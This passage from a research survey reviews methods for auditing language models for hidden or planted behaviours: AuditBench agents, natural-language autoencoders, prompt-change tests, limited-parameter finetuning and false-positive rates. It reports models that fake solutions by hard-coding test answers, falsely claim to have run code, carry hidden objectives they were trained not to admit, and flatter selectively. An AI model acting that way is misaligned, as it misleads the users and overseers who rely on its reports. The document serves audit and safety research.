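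In some runs the agents had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. One model, given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that returned the expected answers to the listed tests and presented it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed active patterns for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was faking its solutions. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

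The judge's task is much easier than the agent's. Suppose there are 200 equally likely behaviours, and a clue fits 20 of them, including the real one. A judge who knows the real one will always say the clue points towards it. An agent that understands the clue perfectly still has 20 candidates and only ten guesses, so it will be right half the time. Researchers who measured only the quality of the clue would therefore greatly overestimate how well the tool helps an agent identify the behaviour.

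Better agents should close part of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and newer models have long surpassed it. A stronger agent would use its tools more and generate more explanations for its observations, but on the hardest models the tools may not have produced a usable clue.

### Descriptions of activations in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to get explanations out of a model without deciding in advance what to ask. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser *V* turns a list of activations *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor *R* has to recover the activations from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

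E[‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²].

A text that omits important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative texts. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Nothing in this formula rewards true statements, and many of the verbaliser's statements are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several positions in the text was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the passage, but they had no direct way to check a claim about why the model did something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect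 understanding among the field's risks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an agent audit the model from the four-team game. Using the autoencoder and ordinary conversation, the agent could find the hidden objective without any training data, which team 4 had failed to do. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help.

The comparison with team 4 is not quite fair. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so building it required the weights, which team 4 did not have. The researchers also read the activations from a layer where earlier work on this model had located the relevant pattern. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

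The agent did better with only the collection that contained the invented documents than with all the training data. When it had records from the later stages of training, it searched those and overlooked the documents, because it tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages.

The autoencoder also helped researchers investigate a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led them to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

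### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

A correct explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict how the model will respond when the input changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea, using ordinary mistakes instead of planted ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplied a random fraction by the first input, rounded down and added the second. Gemma misstated the range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused most of these errors. When the researchers renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

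Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments automatically. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour substantially. In some trials Claude could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the model that had produced the behaviour. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

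The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But for changes that did alter the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In the Gemma example, a description that mentions the names and the mistake is little help unless it also connects them.

The researchers make a similar point about the replies in Russian. A Claude Opus model could guess the cause when they gave it only a description of the behaviour, and the same was true of the other published successes they examined. This weakens the claim that the autoencoder revealed something people could not otherwise have suspected, though it may still have saved time by giving investigators the right idea sooner.

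Reading activations did not help to predict what a model would do when its input changed, which is evidence against using them to identify a decision rule. The test excluded tools that use the weights or intervene in the model, so the results don't rule them out. In the same study, a full investigation by repeatedly changing the prompt cost about one or two dollars, so an auditor who has already noticed a strange behaviour can often find its trigger this way instead.

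### Looking for a habit by training a little

Prompt experiments do not help an auditor who has never seen the behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used further training to look for behaviours that appear only under unknown conditions. They reasoned that a model that already shows a behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it everywhere.

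The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them briefly, allowing only a fraction *p* of the trainable weights to change. Another model scores how strongly the behaviour now appears on new prompts. The result is

*R* = (score when a fraction *p* can change) / (score when all can change).

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

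Earlier researchers found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, claim to have run code it had not run. In the same search, they found no prompts that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights free to change, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on.

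One of the seven was a smaller version of the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The training examples showed endorsement of ideas despite contrary evidence, which is related to the planted behaviour but not the same. An auditor who suspected only excessive praise could therefore have found a warning sign, but the method would not have revealed who received the praise.

The auditor still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues also chose AuditBench models that already showed their behaviour clearly. They did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that the model does not have.

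### Accusing a model that has nothing to hide

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested a model with no planted behaviour in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They pressed it to describe its hidden goal and compared its replies with the 14 AuditBench behaviours. At most 1.5% of replies matched each of 12 behaviours, but 16.5% matched each of the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, because the model often made up a goal such as keeping users engaged.

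False positives can make an audit much less useful. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58% of the time but also flags 20% of harmless models. Only about 13% of the flagged models would then have a hidden behaviour. The 58% comes from an experiment, and the other two starting figures are assumptions.

| | Chance that the model has a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
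| Before the audit | 5% |
| After an accusation | 13% |
| After a clean result | 2.7% |
| After a clean result, if the audit finds only 22% of hidden behaviours | 4.9% |

Most accused models would be harmless, so someone would have to test each accusation, as the agent did when it compared users from different laboratories. The 22% in the last row is the average success rate on the hardest type of AuditBench model. If a real model were that hard to audit, an audit that found nothing would provide almost no reassurance.

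### Planted and natural behaviours

Researchers planted nearly all of these behaviours on purpose, so the results may not apply to behaviours that arise by accident, which may be harder to find. Narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal state. An auditor can often detect the change by looking for concepts unrelated to the prompt, such as reward models when the user has asked for an omelette recipe. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as the name of an input, so nothing looks out of place. This may be why the same kinds of tool helped in auditing games but failed on ordinary mistakes.

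Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained the models not to admit them. Nobody trained Opus 4.6 to hide its habit of answering in Russian, and anyone who received such an answer could report it. People will usually see a natural behaviour that appears often enough to matter, although they may not recognise a pattern in something as mild as praise for one company's staff.

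The AuditBench results support both sides. The same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find in one type of model as in another, only because the researchers had trained the models differently. No single success rate can therefore represent audits in general, and nobody knows which type a commercial model most resembles. Success with planted behaviours, like success with planted shortcuts in image models, shows that a method can work, but not how often it would work on a real fault.

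AuditBench also contained an accidental fault, which forced Sheshadri and colleagues to repeat their experiments. Some models in the first set with the stronger training did not stop at the end of a reply and went on to write the user's next message, because about 11% of the pairs of examples in the training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers found the fault when they used a language model to search 11,060 records of the agent's investigations for behaviour that nobody had planted. It was visible in about a fifth of the records, but the agent's task had been to look for hidden behaviour.
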